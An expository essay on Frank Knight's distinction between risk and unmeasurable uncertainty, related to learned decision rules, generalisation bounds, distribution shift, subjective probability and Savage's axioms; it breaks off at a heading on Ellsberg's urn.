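# Knightian uncertainty and entrepreneurial judgment as a limit on learned decision rules

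## What a learned decision rule assumes

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty that nobody can express as a measured probability. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight argued that many business decisions involve such uncertainty, and that profit goes to the people who make them anyway. Economists have disagreed ever since about what makes a probability unmeasurable. The disagreement now matters in practice because firms hand more and more decisions to rules learned from data, which depend on probabilities estimated from past cases.

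A car insurer with records of a million past policies can look up how often drivers of a given age, in a given kind of car, made a claim, and set a premium from that figure. A founder deciding whether to build a product that nobody sells has no such records. The founder can look at other start-ups, but it is unclear which of them count as similar, and none of them sold this product.

Some terms help to state the difference exactly. A decision rule is a mapping from what someone observes to what they do; "charge drivers under 25 double the base premium" is a simple one. The outcome space is the list of possible states or results to which the decision-maker assigns probabilities. Utility is a number for how good a result is. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over every entry in the outcome space, of the probability of that entry times the utility of the action if it occurs:

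EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected utility. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000. The outcome space contains only fire and no fire. Suppose the sensor reading puts the chance of fire at 1 in 1,000. Staying silent then has an expected utility of −3,000 kroner (0.001 × 3,000,000), and calling has −1,998 (0.999 × 2,000), so the alarm should call. At a chance of 1 in 2,000, the figures are −1,500 and −1,999, so it should stay silent. The threshold is 1 in 1,501. For a house worth 10,000,000 kroner it is 1 in 5,001, so the same sensor reading can justify different actions in different houses.

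### Learning a rule from past cases

A learned decision rule is fitted to past data by statistics or machine learning rather than written by a person. In the most common form, supervised learning, the designer starts with a set of candidate rules and a loss, which is a number for how bad each kind of mistake is. A computer runs each candidate on past cases with known outcomes and keeps the one with the lowest average loss. An insurer might start with 1,000 candidate rules for predicting whether an applicant will claim this year, assign a loss of 1 to each wrong prediction and 0 to each right one, and keep the rule with the smallest share of errors.

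The winner's record flatters it. Seldin compares the procedure to picking an archer for a competition on the strength of one trial shot each: with enough poor archers in the line, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck. A generalisation bound limits how much luck can explain. The simplest one covers a finite set of M rules, n past cases and losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the set satisfies

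expected loss on new cases ≤ average loss on past cases + √( ln(M/δ) / 2n )

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality. For a single rule fixed in advance, the chance that the past average understates the true loss by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of M rules is at most M times that bound. Setting M·e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root above.

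With the insurer's 1,000 rules, a million past policies and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0022. If the chosen rule was wrong on 8% of past policies, the insurer can be 95% confident that it will be wrong on no more than about 8.2% of new ones. Searching a million rules raises the margin only to 0.0029 because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out, the margin depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm. The number of cases matters far more. With ten past cases and 1,000 rules, the margin is 0.70, so a rule that was wrong on one of the ten past cases could be wrong on about eight in ten new ones.

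This bound is too loose to use directly on models with billions of parameters. Seldin warns that with such models, the amount of selection can be too great for even very large data sets. Theorists have better tools for richer sets of rules. The simple bound's guarantee holds even if no rule in the set is the true one and the insurer doesn't know why people crash, but it requires past and future cases to be independent draws from one fixed distribution.

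"Independent" means that one case has no bearing on the next. A hailstorm that damages 5,000 cars in one town produces 5,000 claims, but they provide much less evidence than 5,000 independent claims would. The average may then settle more slowly than the formula implies, or never. "One distribution" means that the same process produces the old and new cases. Otherwise, the past average estimates the wrong quantity, an error the formula does not include, and adding more old cases only makes the wrong estimate more precise. Acting on a prediction can itself change the process. In Seldin's example, a network operator forecasts congestion from past traffic, reroutes the traffic accordingly, and so invalidates the forecast.

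### Distribution shift

Machine learning researchers call the second failure distribution shift, a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one the rule meets in use. If x stands for the inputs (the driver's age, the car) and y for the outcome (claim or no claim), their joint probability can be written as either p(x)·p(y given x) or p(y)·p(x given y), and researchers classify shifts by which factor changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) describe the same three basic kinds, and the table adds business examples.

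| Kind | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift (inputs) | p(x) | p(y given x) | A car insurer with mostly middle-aged rural customers starts selling through an app and attracts young city drivers. Any given driver in a given car is as likely to claim as before. |
| Label shift, or prior probability shift (outcome frequencies) | p(y) | p(x given y) | Thieves get hold of a batch of card numbers, and fraud rises from 1 in 1,000 payments to 1 in 100. Each fraudulent payment looks like the earlier ones. |
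| Concept shift (the relation between the two) | p(y given x) | p(x) | Office staff start working from home, and a clothing chain sells half as many suits at the same prices, in the same shops and season. |

The first two kinds are often repairable. The insurer can give more weight to the young city drivers already in its file, if it has any. The bank can correct for the new frequency of fraud once it knows what that is, though the correction may be large. Suppose a filter catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments. Before the theft, about 8% of flagged payments were fraudulent. Afterwards about 48% are, so the sensible response to a flag is different even though the filter is the same.

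Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental comparison of methods for estimating how common each class is, ranks it as the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in that relation. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* gives the extreme case, in which every probability in a yes-or-no task is reversed. A rule that was right 95% of the time is then right 5% of the time, although the inputs look exactly the same.

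Researchers are still refining these definitions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) measures covariate shift by pairing old inputs with new ones at the lowest total cost of "transport" between them, and then measures concept shift by comparing the outcomes within each pair. This repairs cases in which earlier definitions broke down. It also makes two requirements visible. The analyst needs a space of inputs and a space of outcomes with a distance defined on each, and needs some data from the new process. An insurer entering a new region will have both within months. The founder gets data on the new product only by building it, which is the decision at issue. (Whether a model can notice for itself that a case is unlike its training data is a separate line of research.)

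### Two meanings of judgment

People often say that learned rules lack judgment. In the economics of AI, that word has a narrow meaning that is easy to confuse with Knight's. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) treat recent AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, which they define as using available information to fill in missing information. Textbooks take the utilities in an expected-utility sum as given, but in their model someone has to spend time and effort working them out. They call this work judgment, though "payoff judgment" is a clearer label.

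Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. A machine can estimate the chance of fraud, but to act on that estimate, the bank also needs to know how much it loses by refusing an honest customer and how much by approving a thief.

A small model shows what prediction and judgment each contribute to a decision. A firm chooses between a safe action with a known payoff S and a risky one that pays either R or r, depending on which of two states the world is in, where R > S > r. In each state, the chance that the risky action pays R is v. In an example with S = 60, R = 100, r = 0 and v = 0.5, the first state has a probability of 0.55. With neither prediction nor judgment, the firm plays safe and gets 60, since the risky action is worth only 50 on average. Perfect prediction alone still yields 60, because the firm knows which state it is in but not whether the risky action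 pays R or r there. Judgment alone, which tells the firm what the risky action pays in each state, raises the average to 70 if the time it takes is ignored, because a quarter of the time the firm discovers that the risky action is best in both states. With both, the firm averages 80.

So cheaper prediction can raise the value of payoff judgment. But this kind of judgment is unlikely to be a lasting limit on learned rules. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that AI could not infer a person's utilities outside simple closed settings, but developers have since routinely fitted models to people's stated preferences. In the chapter, they also accept that programmers can encode judgment once someone knows the best action in each state, and they explain self-driving cars this way. Programmers can even write a cautious default for states too rare to study. People still decide the cases in between, but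 their choices may later be studied and automated too. A companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), links judgment to objectives that nobody can yet describe in code, but which objectives those are also changes over time.

Knightian judgment, unlike payoff judgment, means committing resources without a measurable probability to rely on. A decision can require either kind of judgment without the other. Agrawal and colleagues cite a scan report that puts a mass in the liver at 66.6% likely to be benign, 33.3% malignant and 0.1% not real. The physician has the probabilities and needs only payoff judgment to work out what a biopsy is worth in each case. Suppose instead that the founder's product costs 2 million to build and brings in 20 million if it catches on, and nothing otherwise. The payoffs are known, and building is worthwhile if the chance of success is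 above 10%, but the founder has no accepted way to tell whether that chance is 5% or 15%. This problem cannot arise in the safe-and-risky model, because the model assigns probabilities to both the states and the payoffs.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, a later paper by the same economists, comes somewhat closer to describing a founder's situation. It adds "opportunity judgment", the ability to recognise a chance to start or improve a process, which comes before anyone has payoffs to compare.

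### Three meanings of "unmeasurable"

The founder's probability might be unmeasurable for several reasons, and current machine learning papers use Knight's name for different ones. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) equates Knightian uncertainty with epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data could in principle remove. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) separates Knightian uncertainty from reducible uncertainty, and its examples of the Knightian kind include one-off events with no historical analogue. It also excludes from Knightian uncertainty cases where the right distribution belongs to a known family and the decision-maker can say how likely each member is. These cases are one form of what decision theorists call ambiguity, in which the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. Scholars of entrepreneurship also disagree, and the management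 researcher David Townsend went back to Knight's published and unpublished writings because debate over what Knight meant persists. Separating three cases clears up much of the confusion, and each case undermines a different part of the expected-utility sum.

Thin data is the mildest problem. The process is stable and a true p(s) exists, but there are too few comparable cases to estimate it well. The bound still applies, but its margin is wide. With ten comparable launches, the margin is 0.39 even for a single rule fixed in advance. More cases would improve the estimate, if the founder can wait for them.

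When the process that generates cases changes, an estimate of p(s) drawn from plentiful data may accurately describe conditions that no longer hold. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives a pure example, a slot machine with two arms. Before every play, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets the chance of a win to somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. Even a thousand past plays therefore carry no information about the next one. An agent that guards against the worst case chooses the second arm, because its lowest possible chance of a win is higher, and keeps choosing it even after a long run of wins on the first. This strategy depends on knowing the ranges, which a founder rarely does.

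Open outcomes are the hardest to fit into the formula because the outcome space is incomplete: some results have no probability because nobody has conceived of them. An insurer drafting a business interruption policy in 1970 would have listed fire, flood and strikes, but not ransomware. Adding an entry for "anything else" makes the probabilities sum to one, but nobody can say what a given action would be worth in that case.

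Passages in Knight's text support each reading. He writes of cases too few to tabulate, of situations that change while people are learning about them, and of occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgment.

Of the three readings of Knightian uncertainty (thin data, a changing process and open outcomes), only the third seems to add anything to distribution shift. Thin data is a small sample, which statisticians handle without Knight's help. A changing process is distribution shift by definition, and usually concept shift. Open outcomes are harder to absorb. One can always add a new outcome to the outcome space afterwards, give it zero probability in the old process and a positive probability in the new one, and call the result a shift. This is correct, but possible only once somebody has thought of the outcome, which may be years after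 the decision.

Knight's tradition could also help explain when distribution shift occurs. The term refers to a difference between two processes, but its definition doesn't specify when to expect one. If a century of work on uncertainty and profit explains why past cases are so regularly a poor guide to novel, high-stakes business decisions, it adds a reason why learned rules fail in those decisions. If it only reports that past cases are a poor guide, machine learning already has better terms for the problem.

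## 1921: Frank Knight on risk, uncertainty and profit

Knight wrote *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* to explain why profit exists, and he developed his ideas about probability for that purpose. In the economic theory of his day, competition pushes the price of every product down to its cost, including wages, rent and interest. Yet real firms make profits and losses all the time. The book began as a doctoral thesis, which Cornell University accepted in 1916. The thesis won second place in an essay competition in 1917, and the book came out four years later. Emmett, in *Reconsidering Frank Knight's Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, says that Knight and his supervisors attributed the delay to "minor corrections", although Knight had expanded the material on uncertainty and judgment.

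### Three kinds of probability

Knight sorts probabilities by how people can find them. An a priori probability can be calculated. Anyone who knows that a die is perfect can work out that the chance of a six is 1 in 6, and Knight thought it would be ridiculous to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. An insurer can't calculate from principles what share of a town's buildings will burn next year, so it has to count past fires in similar buildings, which gives what Knight calls a statistical probability. In Knight's view, businesses almost never meet a priori probabilities but often meet statistical ones.

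Measuring a probability by counting requires a class of similar cases, and the choice of class affects the answer. Knight mentions that American soldiers in the Philippines had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. The general population includes infants and the very old, so the comparison doesn't show that the Philippines were a healthier place to live. Insurers keep dividing their customers into finer groups to avoid such mistakes, but they can't do so forever because finer groups contain fewer cases. Knight also argues that if the members of a group were exactly alike, they would all meet the same fate under the laws of nature, leaving no probability to measure.

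The third kind of probability is an estimate, for which there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". Knight's example is a manufacturer deciding whether to spend heavily on enlarging a factory. The manufacturer measures what it can, but the conclusion is still an estimate, and nobody can calculate the chance that it is badly wrong or find enough similar decisions to work out that chance from their results. Knight considers using the share of past factory extensions that succeeded, but finds it hard to imagine anyone acting on that figure.

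Knight thought that business people still use probabilities in such cases. A manufacturer estimates the result and also how far to trust that estimate, and the decision depends equally on both. Knight described this confidence as a fraction, like any other probability. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, went through the drafts and found that his supervisor, Allyn Young, had written "Nonsense!" beside the passage. Young thought that business opinions are rarely about just two possible outcomes and usually cover a range of results, some more likely than others, but Knight left the passage in.

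Knight's second and third kinds of probability, statistical probabilities and estimates, differ in degree. He writes that there are "all gradations" between a uniform group of insured lives and a completely unique decision, and that neither extreme occurs in practice. The difference still matters for a learned rule, because before fitting it, someone has to decide which past cases are similar enough to learn from. A generalisation bound takes that decision as given. The decision is difficult for a founder because reasonable people would choose different cases and get different answers.

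### Pooling bottles and pooling decisions

Some champagne bottles burst in the cellar. Knight takes from the nineteenth-century German economist Hans von Mangoldt the observation that this creates no real uncertainty for a producer, since roughly the same share bursts every year. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that each of n bottles bursts with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of burst bottles is np, and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that number, is √(np(1 − p)). Dividing the second by the first gives the relative variation:

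relative variation = √( (1 − p) / (np) )

It shrinks with the square root of n, so a producer with 100 times as many bottles has a tenth of the relative variation. For p = 5%:

| Bottles | Expected to burst | Standard deviation | Relative variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 44% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 4.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 218 | 0.44% |

The large producer can treat breakage as a cost. If a bottle costs 10 francs to make, each surviving bottle has cost 10.53 francs when 5% burst and 12.50 francs when 20% burst. Knight points out that the share of bottles that burst hardly matters as long as it is known and steady, because customers pay for the breakage. A producer with only 100 bottles can get the same result by pooling losses with other producers or buying insurance.

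Pooling works less well when losses tend to occur together. Knight notes that fires spread from building to building, and a hot summer might similarly break many bottles at once. If the losses of any two bottles have correlation ρ, the relative variation never falls below √(ρ(1 − p)/p), however many bottles there are. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.01, that minimum is 44%, so a million such bottles have about the same relative variation as 100 independent ones.

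Someone deciding whether to enter the champagne trade faces a single decision, so n is 1, but Knight thought the main problem was that nobody knows p, the venture's true odds. Someone who knew them could combine the venture with unrelated bets at known odds, and the luck would average out as it does with bottles.

Pooling reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct a wrong probability estimate. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 new ventures, promises a million francs for each failure, and charges 400,000 francs per venture because it expects 40% to fail. If the true figure is 60%, its expected loss is 2 billion francs. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation of their number is under 1% of the mean, so a loss of about that size is nearly certain.

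It could charge more next time, and Knight accepted that people learn something from such results. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London would insure a coronation against postponement, or guarantee the weather in a place with no records. Knight thought that cautious and competent underwriters covered their losses even on the most unusual policies, because their good and bad guesses offset each other. He also described promoters who launched one company after another, expecting most to fail or earn little and relying on an occasional big success, much as venture capitalists do now.

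So, as Knight acknowledges, uniqueness can't be the only reason nobody sells insurance against bad business decisions. He gives two others. The first is that a person's decisions show a regular pattern only after the fact, and a working life is too short for that pattern to be much use in prediction. The second is moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. A founder insured against failure has less reason to choose a good project or work hard on it, and an insurer can't easily tell an honest misjudgment from a careless one.

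### From uncertainty to profit

Knight reaches his theory of profit by elimination. He starts with an economy in which everyone knows the future. Firms compete for workers, land and capital, and bid up what they pay until it equals what the product will sell for, which leaves no profit.

Next Knight allows change, but only change that people can foresee. If everyone knows that demand for champagne will double in ten years, vineyard prices already reflect it. Knight was objecting to the American economist John Bates Clark, who had attributed profit to change itself. Then Knight allows risks with known odds, which firms turn into ordinary costs by insuring or pooling. Another American, Frederick Hawley, had called profit the reward for taking risks. Knight replied that a known risk earns no reward, because anyone can get rid of it for a small fee. Only uncertainty that nobody can measure is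 left to explain profit.

Profit arises because an entrepreneur promises fixed payments before knowing what the product will sell for. Suppose most people in the trade expect a certain set of vineyards, cellars and workers to produce champagne worth 1 million francs. Competition pushes the combined rents and wages close to 1 million. An entrepreneur who believes the champagne will sell for 1.3 million still has to pay only the going rate. If the entrepreneur is right, about 300,000 francs are left over. If the champagne sells for 800,000, the entrepreneur owes the same rents and wages and loses about 200,000.

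If rivals had known that the founder was right, they would have offered the workers and landowners up to 1.3 million, and the profit would have disappeared. Knight therefore describes profit as a margin of error in other people's calculations. It goes to those who bear uncertainty, but they are not guaranteed to make money. If entrepreneurs are generally timid, they bid too little for labour and land, and those who do venture earn large profits, but if they are generally rash, they bid too much and can lose money as a class.

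This part of the theory applies to learned rules more directly than the remarks about unique decisions. Suppose a rule fitted to public records shows that certain old vineyards are worth more than their rent. Rivals with the same records can discover this too, and they will bid up the rent. The rule may still predict harvests accurately, but following it no longer earns a profit. The remaining opportunities are those where shared data do not settle the answer. Past cases can therefore be a poor guide to profitable decisions because competition has already removed the opportunities they reveal. A firm with private data or a better method can still profit until others catch up. The argument concerns only profit, and a rule that earns none may still help a firm avoid losses.

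### Judging other people's judgment

The large company seems to be a counterexample to Knight's theory, because salaried employees make most of the decisions while shareholders who decide very little receive the profits. Knight answers that "Business judgment is chiefly judgment of men."

Knight begins at the bottom of the hierarchy. A machine operator works with irregular material, and no one can foresee the exact movements the work will require. The foreman can still predict quite well whether the operator will cope, so the operator gets a fixed wage. A superintendent judges the foreman in the same way, and so on up to the president. Even a president with complete freedom has the job because somebody else judged them suitable. The uncertainty lies in the decision to appoint them, and the owners bear its consequences. Knight gives the example of a gambling house that pays people a weekly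 salary to play poker with its customers. Every hand is uncertain, but the house has a good idea of how much a skilled player will bring in.

Once an ability is well known, employers compete for it and its reward becomes a wage. Profit depends on abilities that others have not yet recognised, and a single success isn't enough to identify them, because it may be luck. Suppose a good judge of ventures is right 60% of the time and a poor one 50%. An observer would need to see about 150 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of telling the good judge from the poor one at the usual 5% significance level, and few founders make that many decisions as large as entering a new trade.

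A learned rule can build up such a record far more quickly if many firms use it. Like Knight's employer, a firm considering the rule need not know the right answer in each case, only how good the rule's answers tend to be. On Knight's reasoning, the rule's work becomes routine, and whoever chooses the rule and decides which tasks to give it bears the uncertainty. But a record is informative only about similar tasks. Knight says that we judge a person's powers within "a more or less defined field of prediction". A rule that has priced a million car policies, for example, has no record in launching new products.

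Knight also thought that people judge one another mostly by intuition, with little reference to past performance, and that they do this better than they judge situations directly. His evidence was that large organisations exist and work. This evidence is fairly weak, since organisations that chose the wrong people may have closed. It also gives no reason to think that intuition about faces and personalities would help anyone judge software.

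### Keynes on evidence

The English economist John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Probability* in the same year. Knight's analysis starts from classes of cases, whereas Keynes treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, so it can apply to an event that happens only once. Keynes thought that many such probabilities have no number, and that some pairs can't even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, for example, he denies that rain must be more likely than not, less likely, or equally likely. The founder who should build if the chance of success is above 10% may be in the same position, with evidence that doesn't place the chance above or below the threshold.

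Keynes also distinguishes a probability from the weight of the evidence behind it, which is roughly the amount of relevant evidence. If an urn contains equal numbers of black and white balls, the probability of drawing a white one is a half. If the proportions are unknown, Keynes still puts the probability at a half, but with less weight. More evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability. Knight discusses a similar urn with unknown proportions and concludes that a person forced to bet would have to treat the chances as equal. Keynes was unsure how far weight should influence a decision, and neither of them offered a rule for acting on little evidence.

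Gerrard (2022), in *The Road Less Travelled*, finds a parallel to Knight's approach in the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, who applied numerical probability only to classes of events, not to single cases. Keynes's view is more useful to the founder, because it lets different kinds of evidence support a conclusion about one venture even if no class of similar ventures exists.

### What did Knight mean by uncertainty?

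*Knightian Uncertainty in Entrepreneurship Research* (Dorobat, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 238 articles from seven disciplines over 60 years. It found considerable agreement within disciplines on how to discuss Knightian uncertainty, but not between them. Knight's writing is partly responsible for the disagreement. In the book *Uncertainty and Enterprise*, Bhidé recounts that Knight's student George Stigler admired the chapters on perfect competition but thought the part on uncertainty lacked "substantive structure". Bhidé (2025), in a work of the same name, sets out to modernise the idea for present-day economics.

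Knight said that business people attach fractions to their opinions, but he thought they lacked a group of cases against which anyone could check those fractions. On the most familiar reading of his distinction, uncertainty means that people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Economists who believe that a rational person can always assign a probability, among them Milton Friedman, have rejected the distinction for that reason, but assigning a probability does not supply the group of cases that Knight thought was missing.

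In 1987, Stephen LeRoy and Larry Singell argued instead that Knight's uncertainty refers to risks for which insurance markets fail, chiefly because of moral hazard. His remarks about insuring business decisions fit this reading well, particularly his admission that uniqueness alone doesn't explain why such insurance is missing. Two other passages count against it. Knight calls the typical business risk "uninsurable (because unmeasurable and this because unclassifiable)", so the lack of insurance is a consequence of uncertainty rather than its definition. Early in the book, he also writes that if a risk is measurable but moral hazard prevents ordinary insurance, businesses will find some other way to pool it. In his theory, then, a measurable risk would produce no profit even if moral hazard were severe. Moral hazard explains why an outside insurer can't pool such risks and why firms grow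 large enough to pool some of them themselves.

Townsend and colleagues argue that Knight was making a deeper claim, that the entrepreneur cannot know all the possible outcomes. In their account, he combined three ideas: the world is partly undetermined, people have only partial knowledge of it, and they act on subjective beliefs. Their evidence, which includes Knight's student notes and his correspondence with Young, shows convincingly that he rejected the view that chance is merely a name for ignorance.

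It is less clear that this separates uncertainty from risk. Knight's strongest statements about an undetermined world concern coins and dice, whose probabilities are the easiest to calculate. In the same chapter, he says that far more of the world is knowable than we have the power to know, so any real inconsistency in it "may be ignored" as a practical limit on knowledge. Elsewhere he does trace profit to the "inherent, absolute unpredictability of things", so the text is not consistent. But the manufacturer with the factory can easily list what might happen, and the problem is a lack of comparable decisions. Knight does mention events that nobody expected, but he adds them to a list of the factors in uncertainty "for completeness", with a "perhaps".

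Bhidé stays closer to the factory example and stresses that Knight's uncertainty is routine. He treats uncertainty as doubt that arises from information people know they are missing, and deliberately leaves out unknown unknowns. He contrasts a drug trial with a murder trial. Regulators assessing a drug want many observations of the same kind, while a jury considering one crime learns more from a few fingerprints, some DNA and a witness than from a hundred copies of the same fingerprint. This recalls Keynes's weight of evidence and suggests that better information can reduce uncertainty about a single decision without turning it into a statistical probability.

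Of the three meanings of "unmeasurable", Knight's text gives most support to a severe form of thin data, in which there are few comparable cases and no agreed way to say which cases are comparable. A changing process has the next most support, as a cause of thin data. Knight held that in an unchanging world people would know the future exactly, and change is one reason old cases stop being comparable, although change that follows a known law does no harm. Open outcomes have the least support. This makes it harder to cite Knight against learned rules, because open outcomes are the one meaning that the concept of distribution shift does not easily cover.

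## 1926–1961: Subjective probability and Ellsberg's urns

Knight's manufacturer had no group of comparable decisions from which to measure a probability. In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave a talk on how to measure one without such a group, from the bets a person would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed much the same idea over the next few years. This idea led to the strongest objection to Knight, that a consistent person always has a probability, even for a unique event.

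### The betting argument

Suppose a ticket pays 100 if the founder's product catches on and nothing otherwise. If the founder would buy or sell this ticket at a price of 10, de Finetti takes the founder's probability of success to be 10/100. In general, for a price P and a prize S,

p = P / S

*De Finetti on Uncertainty*, an article on his lesser-known Italian writings, explains that he regarded every event as a single case, even a coin toss, so unique events posed no special problem for him. He thought that probabilities exist only in people's minds. They are not arbitrary, though, because some sets of betting prices let another person arrange bets that guarantee the founder an overall loss. Philosophers such as Hajek call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

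Suppose the founder prices three tickets, each with a prize of 100. The ticket for a big success costs 10, the one for a modest success costs 20, and the one for any success costs 40. A trader sells the founder the "any success" ticket for 40 and buys the other two from the founder for 30 in total.

| Result | Prices paid and received | Prize the founder collects | Prize the founder pays out | Founder's total |
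|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big success | −10 | 100 | −100 | −10 |
| Modest success | −10 | 100 | −100 | −10 |
| Failure | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |

If the founder had priced "any success" at 25, the trader would have taken the other side of every bet and won 5. Only a price of 30 is safe, so the probability that one of several mutually exclusive results happens must equal the sum of their probabilities. De Finetti proved that prices rule out a Dutch book exactly when they follow the ordinary rules of probability.

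Conditional bets give the rule for learning from evidence. Suppose the founder plans a trial run and thinks there is a 50% chance that it goes well, and a 20% chance that it goes well and the product then catches on. Consider a ticket that pays 100 if the trial goes well and the product catches on, and refunds its price if the trial goes badly. To avoid a sure loss, the founder must price it at 40, because 20% divided by 50% is 40%. If the founder priced it at 50, a trader could sell the founder this ticket, buy from the founder for 20 a ticket that pays 100 if the trial goes well and the product catches on, and charge the founder 25 for a ticket that pays 50 after a good trial. The founder would then lose 5 whatever happened. If the founder keeps to the price of 40 after a good trial, they will put the chance of success at 40%, as Bayes' rule prescribes.

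The argument's weak point is the assumption that people will buy and sell at the same price. A founder might pay at most 5 for the first ticket and refuse to sell it for less than 15. If the founder turns down every trade at prices in between, nobody can force a sure loss on them.

The price of insurance can differ from the insurer's probability of a loss. De Finetti argued that Knight's distinction had no practical importance, because Lloyd's was willing to insure against the capture of the Loch Ness monster. But *De Finetti on Uncertainty* also cites experiments in which insurers charged more when the probability of a loss was unclear. Actuaries in surveys started from the expected loss and added an extra amount, with no apparent common method. Dividing such a premium by the sum insured would overstate the insurer's probability.

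### Savage's theorem

People can decline a bet, but the founder must either build the product or not. The American statistician Leonard Savage showed in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954; second edition 1972) that choices between actions can also reveal probabilities. In his example, a man takes over making an omelette from his wife, who has already broken five good eggs into a bowl. A sixth egg may be rotten. The table gives Savage's three acts and their results, with made-up utilities in brackets.

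| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (1) | No omelette (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette and a saucer to wash (0.95) | Five-egg omelette and a saucer to wash (0.75) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette and a good egg wasted (0.78) | Five-egg omelette (0.80) |

Savage's theorem rests on seven axioms about how a person ranks acts. In plain words, they are:

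1. The person can compare any two acts, and the ranking never goes round in a circle.
2. If two acts have the same result in some event, the choice between them doesn't depend on what that shared result is. Economists usually call this the sure-thing principle.
3. A better result is better whichever event it comes with.
4. Which of two events the person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize.
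5. The person prefers at least one result to another.
6. The person can divide the possible states so finely that changing the result in any one piece never reverses a definite preference.
7. If one act is at least as good as every single result of another, it is at least as good as that other act, even when there are infinitely many results. The same holds for "at most as good".

An observer can find a person's probability for an event by offering the same prize on different events and seeing which one the person chooses. Suppose the founder prefers winning 1,000 if the product catches on to holding 12 tickets in a 100-ticket lottery for the same prize, but prefers the lottery with 13 tickets. The founder's probability of success is then between 12% and 13%. Lotteries with more tickets narrow the range to a single number.

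The observer next assigns utilities, setting that of no omelette at 0 and that of a six-egg omelette at 1. If the cook is indifferent between a certain five-egg omelette and a gamble with an 80% chance of a six-egg omelette and a 20% chance of none, then the five-egg omelette has a utility of 0.8.

Savage proved that anyone who obeys all seven axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility with one particular set of probabilities. With the utilities in the table, the bowl is best if the chance of a rotten egg is below 6.25%, the bin is best above about 77%, and the saucer is best in between. A cook who obeys the axioms and uses the bowl therefore acts as if the chance were at most 1 in 16, even if the cook has never thought of a number.

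A Bayesian learner, a person or program that starts with probabilities (its prior) and revises them by Bayes' rule, therefore has an answer in every case. Before any data arrive, it uses its prior. The statistician Dennis Lindley demanded that critics say which of the axioms they reject, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) starts from that challenge.

Economists had begun to use subjective probability against Knight before Savage's book came out. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow considered the argument that probabilities are long-run frequencies and so are irrelevant to someone who can't repeat a decision many times. He replied that the argument has no force if probabilities are degrees of belief. Milton Friedman, who had worked with Savage, went further. *Radical uncertainty*, an essay from the European finance forum SUERF, quotes his verdict on Knight's distinction: "I do not believe it is valid". Friedman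 thought economists could treat people "as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event".

Friedman's claim is hard to reject for someone who obeys the axioms and can list the possible events. Whether people obey the axioms is an empirical question, and "conceivable" excludes events nobody has thought of.

### Small worlds

Savage's states have to cover everything that could affect the results. He imagines a cook making a six-egg omelette who doesn't know whether an egg is rotten, or whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelette. Savage replaces the original two states, good egg and rotten egg, with four, one for each combination of the two unknowns. An insurer in 1970 that didn't know how long a strike might last could likewise add states for different lengths. It couldn't add a state for ransomware, because no one had thought of that possibility.

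Savage's theory treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of plan, which he summed up as "Look before you leap". Taken literally, it would require a person to choose a plan for the rest of their life at once, covering every possible state of the world. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and thought people couldn't even plan a picnic or play chess that way. In practice, they apply the theory to "small worlds", simplified problems with few enough states and acts to examine in advance. He couldn't say how to choose a small world, and believed it might be a matter of "judgment and experience".

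His stated reason is the size of the task, which isn't quite the problem of open outcomes. The rules of chess determine every possible position, but there are too many to go through. More computing power helps with chess, but it wouldn't have helped the insurer in 1970, which could have satisfied all seven axioms on its own list of events and still sold a policy that covered ransomware without charging for it.

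*The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017) applies to learning the distinction between small worlds, where the learner knows the full structure of the situation, and large worlds, where it doesn't anticipate everything that might be relevant. The book examines learning procedures that remain open to new concepts. One simple rule from statistics sets the chance that the next observation is of a new kind at 1/(n + 1) after n observations. After 99 insurance claims of familiar kinds, that is 1%. A Bayesian insurer can therefore expect surprises and reserve some money for them, but it can't use the rule to work out what a surprise would cost or which policies it would affect.

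### Ellsberg's urn

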